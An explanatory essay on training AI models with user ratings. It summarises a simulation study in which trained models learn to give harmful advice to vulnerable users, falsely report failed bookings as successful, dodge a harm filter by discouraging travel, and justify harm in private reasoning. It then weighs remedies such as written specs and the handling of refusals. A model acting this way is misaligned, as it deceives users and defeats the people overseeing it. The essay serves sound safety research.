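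Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. Another copy of Llama played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10, except in the advice setting, where GPT-4o-mini took this role because Llama was not realistic enough. The reward was the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the simulated user gave each. For example, a 70 per cent chance of an 8 and a 30 per cent chance of a 5 gave a reward of 7.1.

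The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They trained the model on these labels with KTO, the method for learning from unpaired good and bad examples, then collected new conversations with the updated model and repeated the process.

Before training, the model behaved well in almost every case outside the advice setting. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to do what the ratings rewarded. In the therapy setting, a pharmacist with a lottery habit wondered about selling medicine from work to pay for tickets, and the trained model praised the plan and told her how to avoid getting caught. In the booking setting, the software always returned an error that the user couldn't see. The model learned to claim the booking had succeeded, ask for more details as though nothing had gone wrong, or suggest the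 trip was a bad idea anyway.

In the advice setting, the model left out the drawbacks of things such as smoking or skipping medication, and users became much more likely to try them. Williams and colleagues had arranged for users who tried them to have a good experience, so they gave higher ratings later. Models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour, so the result isn't specific to Llama.

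### Two users in a hundred

Most people with a drinking problem would not reward a therapist for offering them a drink, so the researchers ran the therapy setting again with two kinds of user. A minority, described in their background notes as easily led or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded harmful encouragement. The others, described as independent, rewarded sound advice. Even when the minority made up only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while treating nearly everybody else properly.

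A little algebra shows why so small a group can matter. Let $p$ be the share of users who reward harmful encouragement, $g$ the reward the model gains by encouraging one of them, and $l$ the reward it loses by doing the same to anyone else. If the model treats everybody alike, encouragement changes its average reward by

$$pg-(1-p)\,l$$

With $p$ at 2 per cent, this is positive only if $g$ is more than 49 times $l$, so the majority's ratings protect the minority. If the model can tell the two groups apart, it can encourage only the first group, and its average reward changes by $pg$, which is positive however small the group is. Honest ratings from the other 98 per cent no longer help, because they concern conversations in which the model already behaves well.

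The model learned to target certain users even when the notes didn't call them gullible. In one version, the groups differed only in their favourite colour, and the model learned to target people who liked red. It learned this faster than when the notes said "gullible", possibly because that word had made it more careful. In another version, the groups began with identical descriptions, and the model had to work out from the conversation which group a user belonged to. With half the users in each group, it behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with users who rewarded harmful behaviour and 20 per cent of conversations with the others. If fewer users welcomed the harmful encouragement, the model would lose more reward by misjudging them, so it would probably take fewer risks.

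### Remedies that hid the problem

Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to stop the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up three-quarters of the data. They did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests might think the problem was fixed.

Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity were unreliable tests for the harmful behaviour. The trained models often scored about the same as the original, and the difference disappeared when only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful advice. Benchmark questions rarely contain the cues that trigger the behaviour, so the tests did not detect it, much as they did not detect the planted falsehoods in *LLM Hypnosis*.

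The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to filter conversations with harmful replies out of the training data. They tried versions of the filter that used a general instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and one that turned the removed conversations into negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version clearly worked best. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter caught most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model being trained could learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

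In the booking setting, filtering made the behaviour harder to detect. The filter caught false claims that a booking had succeeded, and the model stopped making them. It then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. GPT-4o-mini often missed this because doubts about the weather can be reasonable. A judge has to connect those doubts with the error message just before them to recognise the trick.

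Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable safeguard either. When the researchers let a trained model reason on a private scratchpad before answering, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They suggest that training on approval taught the model to justify whatever earned high ratings.

### Evidence from real people

Williams and colleagues didn't run a trial with real users, partly because training a chatbot on the reactions of people with addictions would be unethical. They set out to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. In their simulations, booking software failed every time and trying a harmful drug reliably led to a good evening, which isn't true in real life. Most importantly, a language model generated the vulnerable users' feedback, following instructions the researchers wrote.

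Simulated users also rate far more often than people do. The experiment labelled an eighth of all conversations, whereas users of the coding assistant Cider Chat rated 0.6 per cent of replies. At that rate, a million replies would include about 120 ratings from a 2 per cent minority of users. A large service could collect that many within minutes, but they would be mixed with thousands of others, and nobody has shown how many a model would need to identify those users.

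The Claude ratings make the basic premise more plausible, since some real users approve of replies that mislead them. About 2 per cent of ordinary Claude conversations showed moderate or severe vulnerability, such as acute distress or a major upheaval in the user's life. That share happens to match the smallest group in the experiment, but most vulnerable people may still prefer good advice. Disempowerment potential was more common in conversations with more vulnerable users. This could be because Claude treats them differently, or only because they ask for validation more often.

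Experiments with people support parts of the argument. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, which found that training on human judgements can lead a model to mislead its evaluators about factual and coding questions. *Who's in Charge?* cites a 2025 study by Myra Cheng and colleagues, in which talking to a sycophantic chatbot about a real quarrel made people less willing to repair the relationship. It also cites two randomised trials of longer use that found no discernible lasting benefit to well-being. One also found that people readily follow a chatbot's personal advice.

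Large-scale training on real approval has so far produced milder faults than the simulations did. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered people, and Meta's assistant learned to say goodbye too often when researchers rewarded it for heart reactions. Both companies combined user approval with other rewards, whereas the basic experiment used simulated ratings as the only reward. But Meta measured safety with hostile prompts, which would not reveal a model that gives harmful advice only to the few people who welcome it.

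The simulated conversations were also short, with one or two replies from the model. Training on conversations with up to ten replies was unstable and did not make the behaviour worse, which may reflect the training method more than any real limit. A short simulation leaves out what happens afterwards. A real traveller would discover at the hotel desk that there was no reservation, and might go back and press thumbs-down. Such complaints would make lying about bookings less rewarding. They would discourage false reassurance about a drinking habit much less, because the damage may take years to appear and the user may never connect it with the chatbot.

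## How an assistant should weigh a thumbs-down against accuracy, safety and the user's interest

Developers need to consider ratings without simply obeying them, because a thumbs-down often marks a real fault, but some users approve of replies that mislead them. Companies and researchers have proposed five main ways of using ratings, and most companies combine several.

### A small weight in the reward

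OpenAI kept user ratings as one reward among several even after the sycophantic update of April 2025, and Han and colleagues did the same with heart reactions at Meta. The best argument for this is that users know things no other signal captures, such as whether a recipe worked for them. A small weight lets their ratings decide between replies that score about equally on the other signals. OpenAI also argues that a wider range of reward signals produces better models, although each signal "has its quirks".

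But on personal and open-ended questions, where the other signals barely favour one answer over another, even a weight far below the 0.4 in the example of the losing business can push the model towards flattery. Nie and colleagues, who trained Meta's character chatbots, say that how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning is still an open research question. They relied mainly on paid annotators, whose judgements they could control for quality, and used predicted thumbs-ups only to select training examples.

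### A list of replies to investigate

A developer can treat a thumbs-down as a reason to look at a reply, then use human review, a test or a reliable source to determine what was wrong. OpenAI did something like this when it tested GPT-5.5 Instant on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. It also avoids the problem that most worries critics such as Emmett Shear, because the developer never rewards the model for pleasing anyone.

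A thumbs-down can help a team choose which replies to check as long as it makes a fault more likely. Paid raters found fault with about half of the BlenderBot 3 messages that users had marked down, compared with 18 per cent of the unrated ones. At those rates, a team that can check 1,000 replies a week would find about 500 faults if it checked only thumbs-downs and 180 if it checked only unrated replies. It should still check some unrated replies, because users can't mark errors they don't notice. If it checked 700 thumbs-downs and 300 unrated replies, it would find about 400 faults and also learn how common unreported faults are.

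Checking takes time, and automated judges miss some faults that users point out. But developers also have evidence that doesn't depend on ratings. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company withdrew a version of its o4-mini model in June 2025, less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content.

### One user's settings

Many complaints are about taste, and a user's taste is a good guide to what that user should get. Jin et al. and Kleine Buening et al. showed that a model can adapt to individual users without imposing their preferences on everyone. Mistakes about taste are also easy to correct, since a user who asked for short answers can ask for long ones again.

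Settings can also protect people from a default that suits the majority. In January 2026 OpenAI reduced the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a problem at its standard setting, because users seemed to prefer faster responses. People notice at once that an answer is quick, but may never notice that a slower one would have been better. Those who wanted more thorough reasoning could still choose a longer setting. (OpenAI shortened one of the longer settings too, by accident, and restored it in February.)

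A model that adapts to one person can still flatter that person. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, therefore lets personalisation in its own consumer products change only the lowest level of rules, which covers matters such as tone and format. A user's settings can make ChatGPT blunter or warmer, but they should not make it agree with false statements.

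### A more considered judgement

People may think differently about a reply once their first reaction has passed. The readers in Khambatta and colleagues' experiment enjoyed the "ideal" articles less but felt better off for having read them. This supports asking people what they think instead of relying on the button they press in the moment.

Facebook now does this for Reels, its short videos. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey shown in randomly chosen viewing sessions. Its only question is "To what extent does this video match your interests?", and people answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta converts the answers to yes or no and weights them to correct for differences between people who respond and those who don't.

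The engineers then trained a small model to predict these answers. Its inputs include the main ranking model's existing predictions of what each viewer will do. The survey collects only thousands of answers a day, but the small model can estimate how anyone would answer about any video, even if they were never surveyed. Facebook modestly boosts videos with high predicted scores and demotes those with low ones.

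Meta's older rules for guessing people's interests turned out to be poor:

| Measure | Older rules | Survey-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all guesses that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Share of predicted matches that were real matches | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Share of real matches that the method found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Together these figures imply that viewers considered about 39 per cent of the videos a match, so a rule that always guessed "no match" would have been right 61 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the older rules.

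In A/B tests with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4 per cent, low ones fell by 6.84 per cent, and engagement rose by 5.2 per cent. The change in ratings was partly to be expected, because Meta had trained the model to predict them. The rise in engagement is separate evidence that people liked the result, but it doesn't show that the result was good for them.

Random sampling removes much of the selection effect in voluntary clicks, although some people ignore the survey. But the question appears just after the video, so it doesn't capture later regret. It is also about interests, so a man trying to give up gambling could truthfully answer that a betting video matches his very well. An assistant's developer could ask a better question a week later, such as whether the advice had helped. By then the user might have found a wrong date or regretted sending a message. Fewer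 people would answer, and some would have forgotten the conversation.

### Written limits

The remaining approach is to set out in a document what the assistant should do and not let ratings override it. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish such documents.

In the Model Spec, OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority. Nobody using the model can override "root" rules, which include a ban on detailed instructions for illegal activities. Users can override "user" rules, but only by saying so explicitly. "Guideline" rules, such as those on tone, can give way to hints from the context. (Two further levels, "system" and "developer", cover instructions from OpenAI and from companies that build on its models.)

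The Model Spec's rule against sycophancy is a user-level rule. The assistant should not change its position just to agree with someone, and the facts it gives should not depend on how a question is phrased. When people ask for criticism of their work, it should be a "firm sounding board" rather than simply praise them. It should not tell even white lies. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that defaults such as truthfulness "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". A thumbs-down is a hint, not an explicit instruction, so by this logic it can change the assistant's tone but not the facts it gives.

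OpenAI tells the assistant to assume that people want to learn, improve themselves and find the truth. If a conversation seems to conflict with a user's broader goals, the assistant should mention this briefly and then respect the user's decision. In October 2025, OpenAI added a root rule that forbids the assistant from forming any relationship that undermines a person's capacity or desire for human relationships. Its release notes list two later revisions of the Spec, in December 2025 and August 2026, but no change to the rule on sycophancy.

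Anthropic takes a similar position in *Claude's Constitution* (2026). Claude should not flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance, except reliance they would endorse on reflection. It can express concern about a risky but legal personal choice, but should respect that the choice is the user's. The two companies differ more on honesty. OpenAI lets developers and users explicitly override its rule against lying, within limits, while Anthropic wants Claude almost never to lie, even to be kind.

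The best argument for written limits is that they can rule out faults that ratings encourage. For example, OpenAI tells its assistant not to end replies with phrases such as "Talk soon!" unless the user has signalled that the conversation is over. Meta's assistant learned this habit from heart reactions, but OpenAI's rule would forbid it however many hearts it received.

### How a limit differs from a weight

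Let $a(y)$ be the quality of reply $y$ by measures other than ratings, $u(y)$ its predicted user rating and $s(y)$ its safety. A weighted sum chooses the reply that maximises

$$a(y)+w_u\,u(y)+w_s\,s(y)$$

where $w_u$ and $w_s$ are the weights on ratings and safety. A constraint instead chooses the reply that maximises

$$a(y)+w_u\,u(y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s(y)\ge s_0$$

Adding ratings and safety into a single score lets a high enough rating make up for a loss of safety, whereas a constraint on safety rules out any reply below the minimum $s_0$, however much people would like it.

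The table compares the two methods on two invented questions. One user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim, and another asks for the usual dose of a common medicine. The weight on ratings is 0.3 and the minimum for safety is 0.8.

| Reply | $a$ | $u$ | $s$ | Sum, $w_s=1$ | Sum, $w_s=10$ | With constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains how to copy the signature | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.37 | 3.17 | Excluded |
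| Declines and offers help with an appeal | 0.5 | −0.6 | 1.0 | 1.32 | 10.32 | 0.32 |
| Gives the dose | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.85 | 1.93 | 9.58 | 1.08 |
| Says only "ask a doctor" | 0.2 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 10.05 | 0.05 |

When safety has a weight of 1, the model helps with the forgery, which it would have declined to do without the ratings. With a weight of 10, it declines, but it also refuses to give an ordinary dose because even a small risk outweighs everything else. With the constraint, the model responds correctly to both requests. Any weight between about 1.1 and 6.9 would also work here, but the developer would need one that works for every question, and might have to change it whenever another part of the reward changed.

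A safety constraint treats replies that barely pass and replies that pass easily as equally safe, unless safety also counts toward the overall score. It also depends on a judge that can measure safety. Williams and colleagues' booking model got past a filter by replacing lies with doubts about the weather, which the judge often missed.

Training may also fail to strictly enforce a rule that is written as absolute. OpenAI says its reward signals consider, among other things, whether a reply follows the Model Spec and whether users like it. If OpenAI adds these signals together, user approval could outweigh a violation of even its firmest rule during training. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. It can enforce a rule more strictly after training by testing the model and refusing to release it if it breaks the rule. OpenAI's promise to block launches despite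 good A/B test results is therefore at least as important as the Spec's wording.

### Refusals

Refusals show most clearly that users can dislike a reply that does no harm. Stefan Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see replies from two models and choose the better one. He trained a classifier to separate refusals on ethical grounds from those on technical grounds, such as a lack of up-to-date information. Ethical refusals won much less often than ordinary replies or technical refusals.

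People minded ethical refusals less when the request was highly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal. They also preferred detailed refusals that addressed what they had asked. This suggests that some of the dislike comes from unnecessary or badly written refusals, which a developer can fix without making the assistant less safe.

The size of the penalty does not show how many refusals were mistakes. The people who voted had made the requests, and somebody who wants help with a fraud will prefer the model that provides it. Chatbot Arena also attracts people who want to test what models will do. Liu and colleagues found that in ordinary chats, refusals were about as common before complaints as elsewhere, possibly because people who get a refusal leave or try another chatbot instead of arguing.

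In a second 2025 paper, *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch compared the users' votes with the judgments of two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. Both models rated ethical refusals significantly more favourably than users did, but not technical refusals. This may be because their developers had trained them to refuse some requests too. A developer who replaces users' votes with an LLM judge may therefore produce an assistant that refuses too much. A better check is for people to compare each refusal with a written rule, without seeing how the user rated it.

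### A wrong date

Suppose the assistant that dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1987 gets a thumbs-down. If the user types a complaint, or the product shows the click to the assistant, the assistant should immediately check the date, preferably against a reliable source. It should then give the correct year, 1989, in one sentence and fix anything else in its answer that depended on the mistake. If a check confirms the original answer, the assistant should keep it and show the user the source.

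The developer should wait until somebody has confirmed the error, whether one user or a thousand complained, and then correct it for everyone. The developer should also find out whether the model gets similar dates wrong, and add some questions about them to its tests.

### An unwelcome medical fact

A man with a cold asks whether antibiotics will cure it. The assistant correctly says they won't, because viruses cause colds, and he presses thumbs-down. In a log, this looks the same as a thumbs-down on a wrong answer, so somebody has to check whether the answer was right.

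In the conversation, the assistant should stand by what it said about antibiotics and ask what seemed wrong or unhelpful. It could acknowledge that a cold is miserable, suggest ways to relieve the symptoms and explain when to see a doctor. If he insists that antibiotics work on colds, it should say once more that the evidence is against this and not press the point further. OpenAI recommends the same approach when a user insists that the Earth is flat, with the reply "Scientific consensus says otherwise, but I'm not here to persuade you!"

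If current medical guidance supports an answer that a user marks down, the facts should stay the same for everyone, including that user, but the wording can change. If many people mark down the same correct answer, the developer could write several versions, have a clinician approve them, and use ratings to choose between them. Ratings are useful here because every version is true.

### A refusal to help with fraud

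In one example in the Model Spec, a user asks the assistant to copy a doctor's signature. OpenAI wants the assistant to decline in a sentence, then offer to help the user appeal the insurer's decision or approach a hospital's billing department. If the user presses thumbs-down or repeats the request, the assistant should give the same answer. The insurer and its other customers would bear the cost of the fraud, and they cannot rate the reply.

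New information may still change the answer. A shop owner who asks how people steal from shops may want to prevent theft, and OpenAI tells the assistant to help with that. If an assistant wrongly suspects criminal intent, the user can explain the purpose of the request, and the assistant should then help.

The thumbs-down on the refusal to help with forgery should not make refusals less likely for anyone, and no personal setting should permit forgery. But the developer should regularly review a sample of refusals that users disliked, because ignoring all such complaints would also hide mistaken refusals. If reviewers who know the rule but not the rating decide that the assistant misread harmless requests, the developer should correct this for everyone.

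### A preachy tone

Suppose a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the assistant begins with a list of ethical questions, and the user presses thumbs-down. The assistant should drop the questions and write the plan, without a long apology that would delay it further.

This complaint deserves more weight than the other three, because whether a tone is preachy depends largely on whether people find it so. The assistant can adopt a plainer tone for this user without further evidence. In one of OpenAI's examples, a frustrated user types "I don't want to hear about both sides!" The assistant agrees to follow the user's perspective for the rest of the conversation and explains how to ask for the same in future ones.

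Changing the tone for everyone requires evidence from more than the few people who click a rating button. A survey of randomly chosen users would show whether the irritation is common. The developer can also check the written rules. The Model Spec already gives this reply about tobacco as an example of what not to do. In March 2026 OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.3 Instant with fewer unnecessary caveats and said it directly reflected user feedback.

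The developer must also avoid removing warnings along with the moralising. OpenAI gives the example of somebody who asks whether it is bad to use fentanyl, a powerful opioid, twice a week. The recommended answer explains the risk of overdose, says that fentanyl is often found in or alongside other drugs, and suggests where to get help. The rejected answer begins by apologising that the assistant "cannot in good conscience" endorse the drug. A useful test is whether deleting a sentence would leave the reader knowing less about a danger. By this test, the developer would keep the overdose warning and cut the phrase about conscience.

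### Who decides that the user is wrong?

A company can excuse ignoring negative feedback by claiming to know people's real interests. If it counts every thumbs-up as success and dismisses every thumbs-down as a failure to appreciate what is good for users, no complaint can prove it wrong. Companies also have their own interests, such as avoiding lawsuits or saving money on computing. YouTube defended the limited effect of its buttons partly by warning that filtering out whole topics could create echo chambers, though many of its users had asked for that filtering.

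Overriding a complaint is paternalistic only when the reason for doing so is the user's own good. An assistant that maintains that the Berlin Wall fell in 1989 does so because it is true, and one that refuses to help with fraud does so to protect other people. When the user's own good is the reason, both companies leave the final decision to the user. An assistant that mentions a concern once and then helps is much less paternalistic than one that keeps arguing or refuses.

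Someone still has to decide what counts as a concern. OpenAI assumes by default that people want to improve themselves, and a user who only wants comfort may find this presumptuous. Three safeguards would make such judgements easier to challenge.

One option is to publish the rules the assistant follows. OpenAI argues that a public document helps people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature", and says it has made many changes in response to public feedback. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have nothing specific to dispute. But the company still writes the rules and decides which criticisms to accept, so users can see its choices but don't control them.

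The company can also ask people for their reasons. A bare thumbs-down is easy to explain away as dislike of the truth, but a written complaint that the advice ignored the user's disability or relied on a law that has changed is much harder to dismiss, because a reviewer can check it. The company should also record why it rejected a complaint, so that an outside auditor can look for patterns.

Finally, a developer can test whether users later agree with its decision. Suppose it is unsure whether the assistant should question users' plans to leave their jobs. It could have the assistant raise its concern once with a randomly chosen half of these users and not with the rest, then ask both groups three months later whether the conversation had served them well. If the users who heard the concern were no more satisfied, the developer would have little basis for claiming that it understood users'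 interests better than they did.

Some people will not answer such a survey, and those who do may defend whatever choice they made. A lack of regret is also weak evidence that the choice was good, since some Claude users who came to believe conspiracy theories remained grateful. The survey is therefore better evidence that an override was a mistake than that it was justified. For the same reason, a company should not use it to decide questions of fact, or whether to help one person harm another.
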